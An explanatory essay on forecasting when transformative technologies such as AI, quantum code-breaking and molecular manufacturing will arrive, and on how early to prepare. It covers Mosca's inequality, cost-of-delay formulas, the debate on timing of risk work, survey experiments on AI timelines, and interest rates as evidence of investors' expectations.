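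The other question used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR's "80% time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a system completes 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, when the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours, panelists forecast what the longest would be at the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. That result passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

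Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey of predictions for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. Those forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, and ChatGPT and its successors were already in use. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, found that its combined forecasts on AI questions clearly beat naive baselines. The evidence that people underestimate AI progress is strongest for individual forecasts made several years ahead, and weaker for pooled forecasts over short periods.

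### What a machine can do, and what it changes

The AI surprises were about what systems could do in tests, while the climate disappointments were about price and scale. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air already existed before 2022, and making hydrogen from water and electricity is a much older process. Forecasters misjudged how quickly companies would build the equipment and make it cheap. The contrast between AI and climate may therefore partly reflect the difference between inventing a technology and getting it into wide use.

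There is some reason to expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, because electricity did. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. A guess of a century may therefore be much too long for AI to become capable, but about right for it to transform the economy.

Whether people's timelines for AI are too long or too short is still mostly conjecture. In the AI Futures Project's results for 2025, forecasters underestimated the growth of AI revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, accurate forecasters and the public, about the economic consequences of AI, but most of those consequences lie years ahead. Superforecasters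 on the monthly panel raised their average rating of AI's impact on society by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale in nine months, but there is no outcome yet to score these forecasts against.

### Starting from a default timeline

Nobody has measured the accuracy of a default timeline of a century. Doing so will be hard because an early arrival could prove the forecast wrong in any year, but nothing can confirm it until the century is nearly over. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast but not the size of the predicted change, so McCluskey's suspicion that people overestimate how far off large changes are remains untested as a general rule.

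Careful forecasts have been both too early and too late, so a newcomer can't rely on a standard correction such as halving the number. The record does justify using a much wider range. If a careful forecast of thirty years is as accurate as those in Mullins's sample, the event has about a one-in-three chance of coming between 21 and 39 years from now, and a guess made in a few seconds deserves less confidence than that.

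There is a better case for moving forecasts of AI capabilities earlier. The panel estimated when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Experts' recent forecasts of this kind have mostly been too late, so the public's date is probably too late by several years. But the public does not always guess too late, as shown by the Americans who put "AGI", left undefined, two years away.

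People who want more than a first impression can look for a measured trend or a pooled forecast before relying on their own judgment. AI systems may soon make pooled forecasts easy to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems now roughly match superforecasters on its benchmark, although the human comparison forecasts date from 2024. But skill at short-term questions is a poor guide to the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the scored questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about risks by 2100.

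A newcomer also needs to estimate separately when a capability will arrive and when its effects will be felt. A bank worried that criminals will use AI to break into its systems should focus on when the capability will exist, since a few attackers are enough to do harm. A student choosing a profession needs to know when employers will have reorganized their work around AI, which could be decades later.

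## How early should preparation start when the date is uncertain?

Cryptographers have worked on how early to prepare for a technology whose arrival date is uncertain, because a large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Adversaries can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists, so anyone who sends information that must stay secret for a long time takes a risk years before the computer is built.

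### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time should change over soonest. The rule now known as Mosca's inequality needs three numbers:

- *X*, the years for which the data must stay secret;
- *Y*, the years an organization needs to change its systems;
- *Z*, the years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

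The organization should act now if *X* + *Y* > *Z*. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years (*X*), needs 5 years to change its systems (*Y*) and expects the machine in 20 years (*Z*). If it starts now, records it sends just before it finishes the change will need protection until year 30, but the machine is expected in year 20, so the hospital should have started ten years ago.

Few other technologies put past secrets at risk in this way. When no recorded data is at risk, *X* is zero, and the rule compares the time left with the lead time, which is how long preparation takes to start working. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) applies a similar rule to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, adding the years until they begin to switch and the years the switch takes. If they start in 2026, they finish around 2029 to 2031, well before the machine arrives even if it comes as early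 as 2035, but if they wait until around 2033, they may not finish in time. The fixes already exist, so the main danger is that the people who run these networks will take too long to agree.

*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026) points out that Mosca's inequality gives a yes-or-no answer based on a single date. A small change in that date can therefore flip the answer. Shaw cites a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of a code-breaking machine at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. A curve fitted to the higher figures has a median of 10.2 years, and one fitted to the lower figures has a median of 14.8. An organization whose *X* and *Y* add up to 12 years must act under the first median but may wait under the second. Yet the two curves put the chance that the machine arrives within those 12 years at 58% and 37%, and few organizations that would act at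 58% should wait at 37%.

*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) argues that any statistically significant probability of encryption being broken while the data must still be secret is enough to justify acting now. That can't be right for everyone, because it ignores the cost of acting. A company that would lose $1 million if a quantum computer able to break its encryption arrived, and that puts the chance at 2%, should not spend $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

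*GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, uses a threshold instead. An organization waits until the probability of arrival is high enough, a rule that reduces to Mosca's inequality when the date is certain. One deadline can't suit everybody, because some data must stay secret longer than other data. The US standards agency NIST has proposed ending the use of vulnerable encryption after 2035. If the change takes another three years, data that must stay secret for 5 years is at risk from a machine that arrives by about 2043, which *GAUGE* gives a probability of about 18%. For data that must stay secret for 30 years, the date is about 2068 and the probability is about 83%. *GAUGE*'s estimates are much lower than those of Shaw's experts, who gave 51–70% by about 2040, but long-lived data is at greater risk on any reasonable timeline.

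### From a date to a yearly chance

The simplest way to spread the possible arrival date over many years is to assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, *h*, which is the probability that the technology arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The chance that it has still not arrived after *t* years is *S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*ht*), and *h* is 0.693 divided by the median arrival time in years. A median of 100 years means a yearly chance of about 0.7% and a 13% chance of arrival within 20 years. With a median of 20 years, the yearly chance is about 3.5% and the chance within 20 years is 50%.

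Someone who says "about a century" may therefore be accepting a one-in-eight chance that the technology arrives within 20 years. But if the yearly chance starts at zero and rises in proportion to the time elapsed, a median of 100 years gives only a 3% chance within 20 years. People deciding when to prepare need to know how likely an early arrival is, which they can't work out from the median alone.

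The most likely year is also a poor guide to when preparation should start. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short AI timelines, of when AI will match top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

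### What a year's delay costs

Suppose preparation costs *C* and takes *L* years, and a person who is still unprepared when the technology arrives loses *D*. Starting next year instead of now delays protection from year *L* to year *L* + 1, so waiting makes a difference only if the technology arrives between those two years.

For that to happen, the technology must not have arrived by year *L*, which has probability *S*(*L*), and must then arrive during the following year, which has probability *h*. The loss would come about *L* years from now, so at an interest rate of *r* its present value is smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*rL*). The expected loss from waiting one more year is therefore:

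*h* × *S*(*L*) × *D* × *e*^(−*rL*)

Waiting saves *rC*, the interest on money not yet spent. A person should start now if the expected loss from waiting is greater than this saving. With a lead time of 10 years, an interest rate of 5%, a median arrival time of 20 years and a loss of 5*C* if the technology arrives before preparations are complete, the expected loss is 0.0347 × 0.707 × 5*C* × 0.607, or about 0.074*C*. This is greater than the saving of 0.05*C*, so the person should start now.

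| Median | Loss if unprepared | Expected loss from a year's delay | Saving from a year's delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5*C* | 0.074*C* | 0.05*C* | Start now |
| 100 years | 5*C* | 0.020*C* | 0.05*C* | Wait |
| 100 years | 20*C* | 0.078*C* | 0.05*C* | Start now |

Moving the median from 20 years to 100 changes the decision, but so does raising the stakes. The reasoning that McCluskey attributed to newcomers, which uses the size of a change to push its date back, has a weakness because a larger change also puts more at stake. Suppose that a change five times as large seems five times as far off, so that *D* is 25*C* and the median is 100 years. If preparation costs the same, the expected loss from a year's delay is 0.098*C*, compared with 0.074*C* for the smaller and nearer change, so the person has slightly more reason to start.

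The saving is *rC* only if people will have to pay for the preparation sooner or later. This is true of encryption, because an organization that is unprepared when the machine arrives must still change its systems. Other preparation, such as a campaign for safety rules to govern the technology's first use, is pointless once the technology has arrived. Someone who delays that kind of preparation may never have to pay for it, so the saving rises to (*r* + *h*)*C*. With a median of 20 years, this is 0.085*C*, which is more than 0.074*C*, so the advice in the first row changes to "wait". The advice in the other two rows stays the same.

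The formula also gives the loss at which starting now becomes worthwhile:

| Chance of arrival within 20 years | Median | Loss needed if the cost is unavoidable | Loss needed if arrival makes preparation pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 years | 33*C* | 35*C* |
| 13% | 100 years | 13*C* | 15*C* |
| 50% | 20 years | 3.4*C* | 5.7*C* |
| 99% | 3 years | 3.6*C* | 20*C* |

When the cost is unavoidable, McCluskey was right that it hardly matters whether the chance is 50% or 99%, since the loss needed to justify starting early is almost the same. For a skeptic who puts the chance at 5%, the loss must be more than 30 times the cost. That condition is much easier to meet when preparing means reading a book over a weekend than when it means funding a laboratory.

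In the last row, at 99%, the technology has a 90% chance of arriving before a ten-year project is finished. People with very short timelines should therefore look for preparation that works sooner, even if it works less well.

### What the formula leaves out

With a constant yearly chance, the calculation gives the same result every year until the technology arrives, so someone who follows it and waits this year will never start. Planning to wait and then start makes sense only if something will change, such as the yearly chance, the cost or what people know. Suppose again that the yearly chance rises in proportion to time, with a median of 100 years and a loss of 20*C*. The person should then wait about 21 years before starting, whereas with a constant chance and the same median they should start at once.

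The experts whom Shaw cites seem to expect the yearly chance to rise. Their lower estimate was 28% within 10 years. If the yearly chance were constant, that would imply 39% within 15 years, but they said 51%.

The interest rate also matters a great deal. With a median of 100 years and a loss of 5*C*, lowering the rate from 5% to 1% changes the advice from "wait" to "start now", because the expected loss at 1% is 0.029*C* and the saving is only 0.01*C*. Shaw found a similar sensitivity when ranking the data in a national identity system by how urgently it needed protection. Registration records sent from enrollment centers came first at low discount rates, but another store of data ranked above them at 5%.

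The formula also treats preparation as useless until year *L* and perfect afterward. In practice, a half-finished plan may help, and a finished one may need updating.

Finally, *D* may fall on other people. Somebody who studies assemblers to support better policies spends their own time, but nearly all the benefit goes to the rest of society. For a purely self-interested reader, *D* may be close to zero, and then no timeline makes the effort worthwhile. McCluskey's ordinary people might have ignored nanotechnology for this reason even if they had thought it was ten years away.

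### The case for waiting

Early preparation is often aimed at the wrong thing. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. (An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or long-term prospects.) He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that another risk or a different part of the AI problem was more important, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

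McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a technical reason to expect safety research to be more useful closer to the arrival of the first superhuman system. Many safety experiments involve particular AI models, and as that system comes nearer, researchers can be more confident that it will resemble the models they are studying. Some critics of early debate about nanotechnology raised a related objection that speculation diverted ethical attention from existing problems.

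Real-options theory, which applies ideas about financial options to practical investments, puts a value on being able to decide later. Suppose that a foundation can spend $10 million on safety research for one proposed assembler design. There is an even chance that engineers will adopt the design, in which case the research is worth $24 million, and otherwise it is worth nothing. If the foundation spends the money now, its expected net benefit is $2 million. If it can learn within a year whether engineers will adopt the design, and spends the money only if they will, its expected net benefit is $7 million. The option to wait is therefore worth $5 million, ignoring interest.

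Waiting may also make the research too late to be useful. In this example, the foundation should still wait unless the chance of being too late is above 71%. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the year will settle which design wins, the expected profit from waiting falls to $2.5 million, and a 20% chance of being too late cancels the advantage of waiting. The value of an option therefore depends on how quickly useful information arrives.

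Waiting has an additional drawback for encryption. Shaw summarizes a comparison of decision methods by Baradziej, who observed that while adversaries are recording messages, delay loses some of the value that an option would normally preserve. Nothing the organization decides later can protect the secrets already recorded.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against waiting for certainty about AI timelines because the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are already happening. Forecasts can still change a lot before then. He notes that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. Someone who had waited to start a 20-year program until forecasters thought AGI was 20 years away would soon have seen the forecast drop far below the 20 years the program needed.

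The option to wait also requires somebody to monitor progress toward the technology, so a person who assumes it is a century away and never checks again does not have that option. Open Philanthropy suggested this kind of monitoring for atomically precise manufacturing.

### The case for starting early

By the time a technology's effects are clear, people may have lost the power to change it. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

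Collingridge's dilemma does not by itself favor early action, since acting in ignorance can also be a mistake. He recommended choices that are easy to correct, such as keeping several technical options open or building many small units instead of a few large ones that depend on specialized infrastructure. This kind of preparation does not require a correct forecast.

The dilemma is also less disabling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, finds from about forty years of experience that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up, but they did catch up. Their task was easier because the physics and chemistry of pollution were familiar even when the technology was new. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers built in several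 layers of protection.

Late control worked for cars because the damage did not become irreversible in the meantime. The article identifies some harder cases, including technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined, and risks that work through newly discovered mechanisms. Both AGI and the molecular manufacturing Drexler imagined would probably be among these harder cases.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a different reason for acting early. He argues that people should give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives in 10 years, only those working on its safety now or soon will have contributed, whereas many more people will have had time to contribute if it arrives in 50.

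His argument relies on diminishing returns. He suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. Each extra researcher therefore adds about ten times as much to the chance of success in the smaller group.

He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at the following 50 years ("later"), using estimates from colleagues at the institute. The median estimates were that:

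- "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later";
- current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to "soon", because people could see that problem more clearly;
- the "later" problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work aimed at "soon" was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at "later", even though "soon" was less likely. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done today attracts more work in the future. In that model, extra work on the "later" problem was about 50% more valuable.

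He called these models crude, and their inputs were even less reliable. At most five people answered each question other than the one about likelihood, and their answers varied widely. The first model's ratio ranges from about 0.12 with all the lowest estimates to about 153 with all the highest. The likelihood estimate is also from 2015. Someone who shares Ord's current timeline would put that ratio much closer to 1, which strengthens the case for "soon". The reasoning about diminishing returns is more persuasive than any of the numbers.

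Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early arrival because they hate looking silly. Someone may be right to prepare for a 1% chance that the technology comes soon, but 99 times out of 100 it won't, and the effort will look foolish afterward.

Money reserved for later can disappear, too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. One funder it mentions is the FTX Foundation. When the foundation's parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, projects counting on the foundation's future grants got nothing.

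### Work that suits an early start

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the best time to start depends on the kind of work. Ord identified several kinds that gain from an early start even when nobody can see the eventual problem clearly:

- Choosing a direction. People who are heading the wrong way waste less if they find out sooner.
- Improving skills and organizations. Someone who trains at 25 can use the training for longer than someone who trains at 50.
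- Increasing later resources. Ord thought an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it collapse.
- Work in a long sequence of stages. If a problem needs ten stages of a year each, hiring ten times as many people in the last year won't solve it.

Ord was least sure about the last of these, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years. The others produce money, skills, influence or knowledge, which people can redirect when they learn more. For example, if engineers choose a different design of assembler, a trained chemist can switch to it, but research on the original design loses its value.

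In 2014 he therefore recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until after that. He cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, close to the survey's, so by his schedule it is now time for the research on specific risks.

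Even in 2014, Ord thought some specialized research had to come early to show whether a risk is real, to earn academic respect for the subject or to keep supporters interested. Cotton-Barratt's argument adds another reason to do specialized research early, because it may be the only kind that helps if the technology arrives soon. A group can divide the work, with some people preparing for early arrival and others building up resources for later. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more.

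It makes sense to learn about a technology early, even though learning has almost no lead time, because people need some knowledge before they can tell whether a ten-year project is worth starting. If it isn't, they have lost only a little time reading. This supports McCluskey's emphasis on education. Even a reader in 1999 who thought assemblers were probably a century away had reason to spend a few evenings checking, provided they cared about the outcome.

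### Preparing for opportunities

The same calculation applies when a technology brings benefits, except that *D* is the gain an unprepared person misses. Suppose a worker can retrain in two years for $10,000, and being ready when a technology arrives would bring an extra $50,000. At 5% interest, delaying a year saves $500. If the median is 20 years, the expected loss from the delay is about $1,460, so the worker should start. If the median is 100 years, the expected loss is about $310, so waiting is better.

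Some projects lose value if the technology arrives before they have had an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. A book about the risks therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Since people's best option is often several times better than their second best, he guesses that a project taking 5 to 10 years would remain the best choice about half the time.

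Latecomers can often get part of a benefit, which makes *D* smaller and waiting more attractive. A company that trains its staff two years after its competitors may lose some profit and then catch up. A company has more reason to start early if the first one to use the technology can take most of the market.

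## Does believing that a technology is near make people act?

A person may have good reason to start preparing and still feel no urge to. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, suggests why a nearer date might create that urge. According to the theory, people think concretely about near events and abstractly about psychologically distant ones, which feel remote in time, space, likelihood or social relation. Someone who will move house next year thinks about a fresh start, but a week before the move they think about boxes and a van.

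A payroll clerk would picture AI that arrives next year as a program that does her job, but would think of AI that arrives in 2060 more abstractly, as "the changing nature of work". The concrete picture should worry her more, as McCluskey's second link requires.

Construal level theory does not clearly predict whether someone who believes a technology is near will support preparing for it. People tend to think about distant events abstractly, which draws attention to whether a goal is worthwhile, and about near events concretely, which draws attention to whether it is practical and what it costs. A retraining program planned for 2050 may sound fair, while one that starts next year raises questions about taxes and who will teach the classes. A nearer date could therefore make people more worried about a problem but less keen on the remedies.

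### An experiment with three dates

In a survey of 2,440 US adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date changes people's attitudes. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three forecasts, in which "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*.

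UC Merced's press article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the survey, which took place in March 2024. In each forecast, experts expected machine learning and robotics to take over jobs as different as programming, legal clerking, teaching and nursing. The control group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, said how confident they were, rated how much they worried about losing their jobs, and gave their views on several policies.

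Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. They also did not increase support for limiting automation, funding retraining, or providing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found more concern about technological unemployment but no difference in policy preferences.

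In the study's separate analysis of each forecast, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. This is the opposite of what construal level theory would suggest. According to the press article, one possible reason is that people found 2060 more believable than claims of imminent disruption.

Another possible explanation is that the three forecasts had nearly the same effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a difference between two of them has to reach about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing all 1,830 people who read a forecast with the 610 who did not lowers that threshold to about 0.09. Suppose the forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060 raised worry by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12 standard deviations. Only the 2060 forecast would have a significant effect by itself,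 and the three combined would also have one, which is the pattern that Menon and Zhang found. The safest reading is that any forecast of automation made people a little more concerned and that its date made little difference.

The press article says in one place that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious, and in another that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than people who read about distant ones. The abstract supports only the second statement.

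An experiment of this size would also miss small effects, so the result is good evidence only against a large one. A difference between two of the groups has to be about 0.16 standard deviations, or 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, to have an 80% chance of being detected. A nearer date could have raised support for retraining by three points without the experiment detecting it.

### What the null result can show

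The forecasts could affect policy views by changing participants' timelines only if participants believed them, and it seems that most did not. According to the press article, reading a forecast did not meaningfully alter people's views on when job losses would occur, though they may have put automation somewhat sooner. The experiment therefore suggests that showing people forecasts does little to change their policy views, but it does not show whether believing the forecasts would.

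An experiment can miss a large effect of timelines on support for retraining if its groups end up expecting similar dates. Suppose, for illustration, that sincerely expecting automation ten years sooner raises a person's support by 10 percentage points. The nearest and furthest forecasts were 34 years apart, so if everyone had adopted the date they read, support in those two groups would have differed by about 34 points, which Menon and Zhang could hardly have missed. If the groups' own dates ended up only one year apart, the difference would have been one point, and they would almost certainly have missed it.

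The study is therefore a useful test of messages. An organization that plans to tell Americans "experts say 2030" should expect the message to have little effect. But the study is a weak test of McCluskey's claim, which is about people who actually believe a given timeline.

The experiment may also have led few participants to expect the technology sooner than they already did. In 2023, Americans typically guessed that AGI would exist in two years, so a forecast of 2026 would have roughly matched what many participants already thought. A forecast of 2060 would have made their expected date later, if it changed it at all.

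The pooled result is more relevant to whether urgency leads to preparation, because concern rose and policy support did not. But the press article describes the rise in concern as modest. If it was about 0.1 standard deviations, policy support would have risen by only about that much even if all the added concern had turned into support, which is barely enough to detect. If only part of it had, the effect would have been too small to detect.

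Other work suggests the same. Zhang reported in a 2022 paper, *No Rage Against the Machines*, that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) begin their report on a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy by observing that AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue in advanced democracies, even though it is widely expected to transform labor markets. This observation is weaker evidence than an experimental result, because an issue can matter to voters without dividing them, but if people felt that the change was near, they would probably have started to argue about it.

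### Feeling close and knowing the date

Menon and Zhang connect their result to a larger literature, which finds that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. Much of that literature is about climate change, where campaigners have often assumed that people do little because the harm seems to lie in the future and in other countries.

Climate messages are an awkward way to test whether timelines affect action, because they usually change several beliefs at once. A film about floods in the viewer's own town makes the danger seem closer in space, but also more vivid and perhaps more certain. If viewers then support a carbon tax, researchers can't tell which change persuaded them. A film that fails to persuade viewers is also hard to interpret, because they may have already believed that the climate was changing around them, in which case the film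 couldn't make the danger seem any closer.

At least one result points in the other direction. PoliSciData summarizes a study of people who speak both Estonian and Russian. Estonian has no grammatical future tense and Russian does, so the researchers expected speakers of Estonian to separate "today" from "tomorrow" less sharply. They found that languages without a future tense were associated with greater support for future-oriented policies, both in survey experiments on bilinguals and in surveys across countries. When a question involved no obvious timeframe, language made no difference.

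The language used in that study changed how close the future felt without giving anyone a new forecast. Menon and Zhang offered people a new date, which may not have changed how close the future felt. Construal level theory is about how close an event feels, so the two results do not contradict each other. However, some of the difference in policy views could arise because a bilingual person in Estonia may think of different neighbors, politicians and newspapers when answering in Russian.

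The COVID-19 experiments on exponential growth suggest that people also need to know what to do before they will act on a forecast. Participants who worked through the growth step by step became more supportive of social distancing, but the danger was days away and everybody knew the remedy. There is no equally obvious response to a forecast that AI will replace teachers and nurses by 2030.

### Earthquakes with a date

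Earthquake predictions are a test of how whole communities respond to warnings that give a date. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted a moderate earthquake at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas Fault, and gave it about a 95% chance of happening before 1993. It based the forecast on similar earthquakes, which had struck there roughly every 22 years since 1857. The earthquake did not come until September 2004.

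Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted a 50% chance that tidal forces would cause a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, within a day or two of December 3, 1990. Although seismologists rejected his method, families stored food and water, many homeowners bought earthquake insurance, and schools in several states closed for the day, which passed without an earthquake.

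A near date can evidently make people act, even when experts advise them to ignore it. Browning's prediction differed from a forecast of transformative AI in ways that probably mattered. It named a day, so people could not put off their decision until next year. The precautions were familiar and cheap, and families could see their neighbors taking them. Reporters also publicized the prediction heavily, and the region had a history of violent earthquakes, so the date was not the only influence on people. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many would have bought insurance if the same publicity had not included a date.

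The food, water and insurance would have helped in an earthquake at any time, but closing the schools would have helped only if the earthquake came on the day Browning predicted.

### After a missed date

A failed warning makes the next one less believable. Suppose a household thinks a forecaster has an even chance of being sound. If he is sound, the event he warns of happens half the time, as he claims, and if he isn't, it happens 1% of the time by luck. Before his first warning, the household should put the chance that the event will follow it at about 26%.

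When nothing happens, the household should lower its trust in the forecaster from 50% to only 34%, because even a sound forecaster's warnings would be wrong half the time. It should then give his next warning a 17% chance of being right. After four misses in a row, its trust should fall to 6%, and it should give a fifth warning only a 4% chance.

If a forecaster claims to be 95% sure, a single failure cuts the same household's trust in him much further, from 50% to about 5%. Advocates who want people to act on a date therefore face a trade-off. A confident, precise date gives people a reason to act now, but it ruins the advocate's credibility if nothing has happened by then. Saying "over the next few decades" is safe for the advocate but gives nobody a reason to act this year.

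How much a false alarm matters also depends on what people have to do in response. About seven in ten US tornado warnings are false alarms, but taking shelter is still sensible because it takes only a few minutes. Someone who gave up a career to prepare for a technology that didn't arrive will be much harder to persuade a second time, and so will friends who saw it happen.

The household should also judge the forecaster separately from the danger. The Parkfield earthquake came 11 years after the forecast deadline. Missing the deadline was a good reason to doubt the method that produced the date, but not to conclude that the fault had become safe.

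### Why a near date may leave people unmoved

Disbelief is the explanation that best fits Menon and Zhang's results, since participants hardly changed their own predicted dates. The researchers describe Americans' beliefs about automation risks as "stubborn", but this stubbornness may be reasonable given how often technology forecasts fail.

Helplessness is another possible explanation. A nurse may fully accept that AI could take over much of her work by 2030 but have no idea what to do about it. That would explain why she doesn't retrain or save. It explains her survey answers less well, because agreeing that the government should pay for retraining takes no effort or skill, although she may doubt that such programs work.

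People may also leave preparation to others because most of the benefit of their own efforts would go to everybody else. This explains why people don't donate or volunteer better than it explains why Menon and Zhang found no increase in support for policies, since even a selfish person should welcome a policy that makes governments and companies do the work.

Finally, someone can believe that a technology is near but doubt that it will change much soon. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey of economists who were highly confident about AI's coming capabilities, but whose median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year through 2030, only slightly above recent levels. They explained that earlier technologies such as electrification, the automobile and the personal computer had taken a long time to show their effects. Someone who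 thinks this way could move their forecast for AGI five years earlier and still expect the next five years to be much the same.

A campaign that gives people better evidence about when a technology will arrive can help only those who fail to act because they doubt it is near. People who feel helpless need something they can do, and those who doubt the consequences need an argument about how the technology will affect the economy.

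### What interest rates say about investors' timelines

Investors are a better test in one respect, because an investor who correctly expects transformative AI sooner than everyone else can profit without waiting for a government program or anyone else's cooperation. If people act on their sincere beliefs about timelines anywhere, they should do so in financial markets.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) worked out how investors' timelines should affect real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They considered two outcomes: aligned AI, which does what people want, raises world economic growth above 30% a year, or unaligned AI causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, because an extra dollar will mean less to them later, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead. Either expectation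 leads them to save less and borrow more, which raises real interest rates.

The textbook version of this reasoning is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of death, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, *γ* at 1 and no chance of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 30%, the rate rises to 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds one percentage point to the rate.

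A long-term bond averages over the years until it is repaid, so its yield, the annual return that a buyer locks in, should rise well before the technology arrives. If investors were certain that 30% growth would begin in 20 years, a 30-year bond would have 20 years at 3% and 10 years at 31%, for an average of 12.3%. When investors are unsure, the yield rises much less:

| Chance that 30% growth begins in 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
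|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The relationship is lopsided because the bond is worth most to people in a future without transformative AI, so that future has the most influence on its price. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI within 20 years, but poor evidence against their giving it a 10% chance. The extra 0.3 points that a 10% chance would add could easily be hidden by other influences on interest rates.

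Chow and colleagues had first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time, and investors had long timelines, or markets were radically underestimating it. The second possibility would mean that even people with money at stake had failed to think the matter through.

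Chow and colleagues checked whether growth and interest rates are connected in practice. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates came before faster growth. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the data points are not independent. They found similar results when they calculated real rates from ordinary bonds, using professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries over 30 years. However, none of the four countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, and a relationship that holds for growth between 1% and 4% may not hold at 30%.

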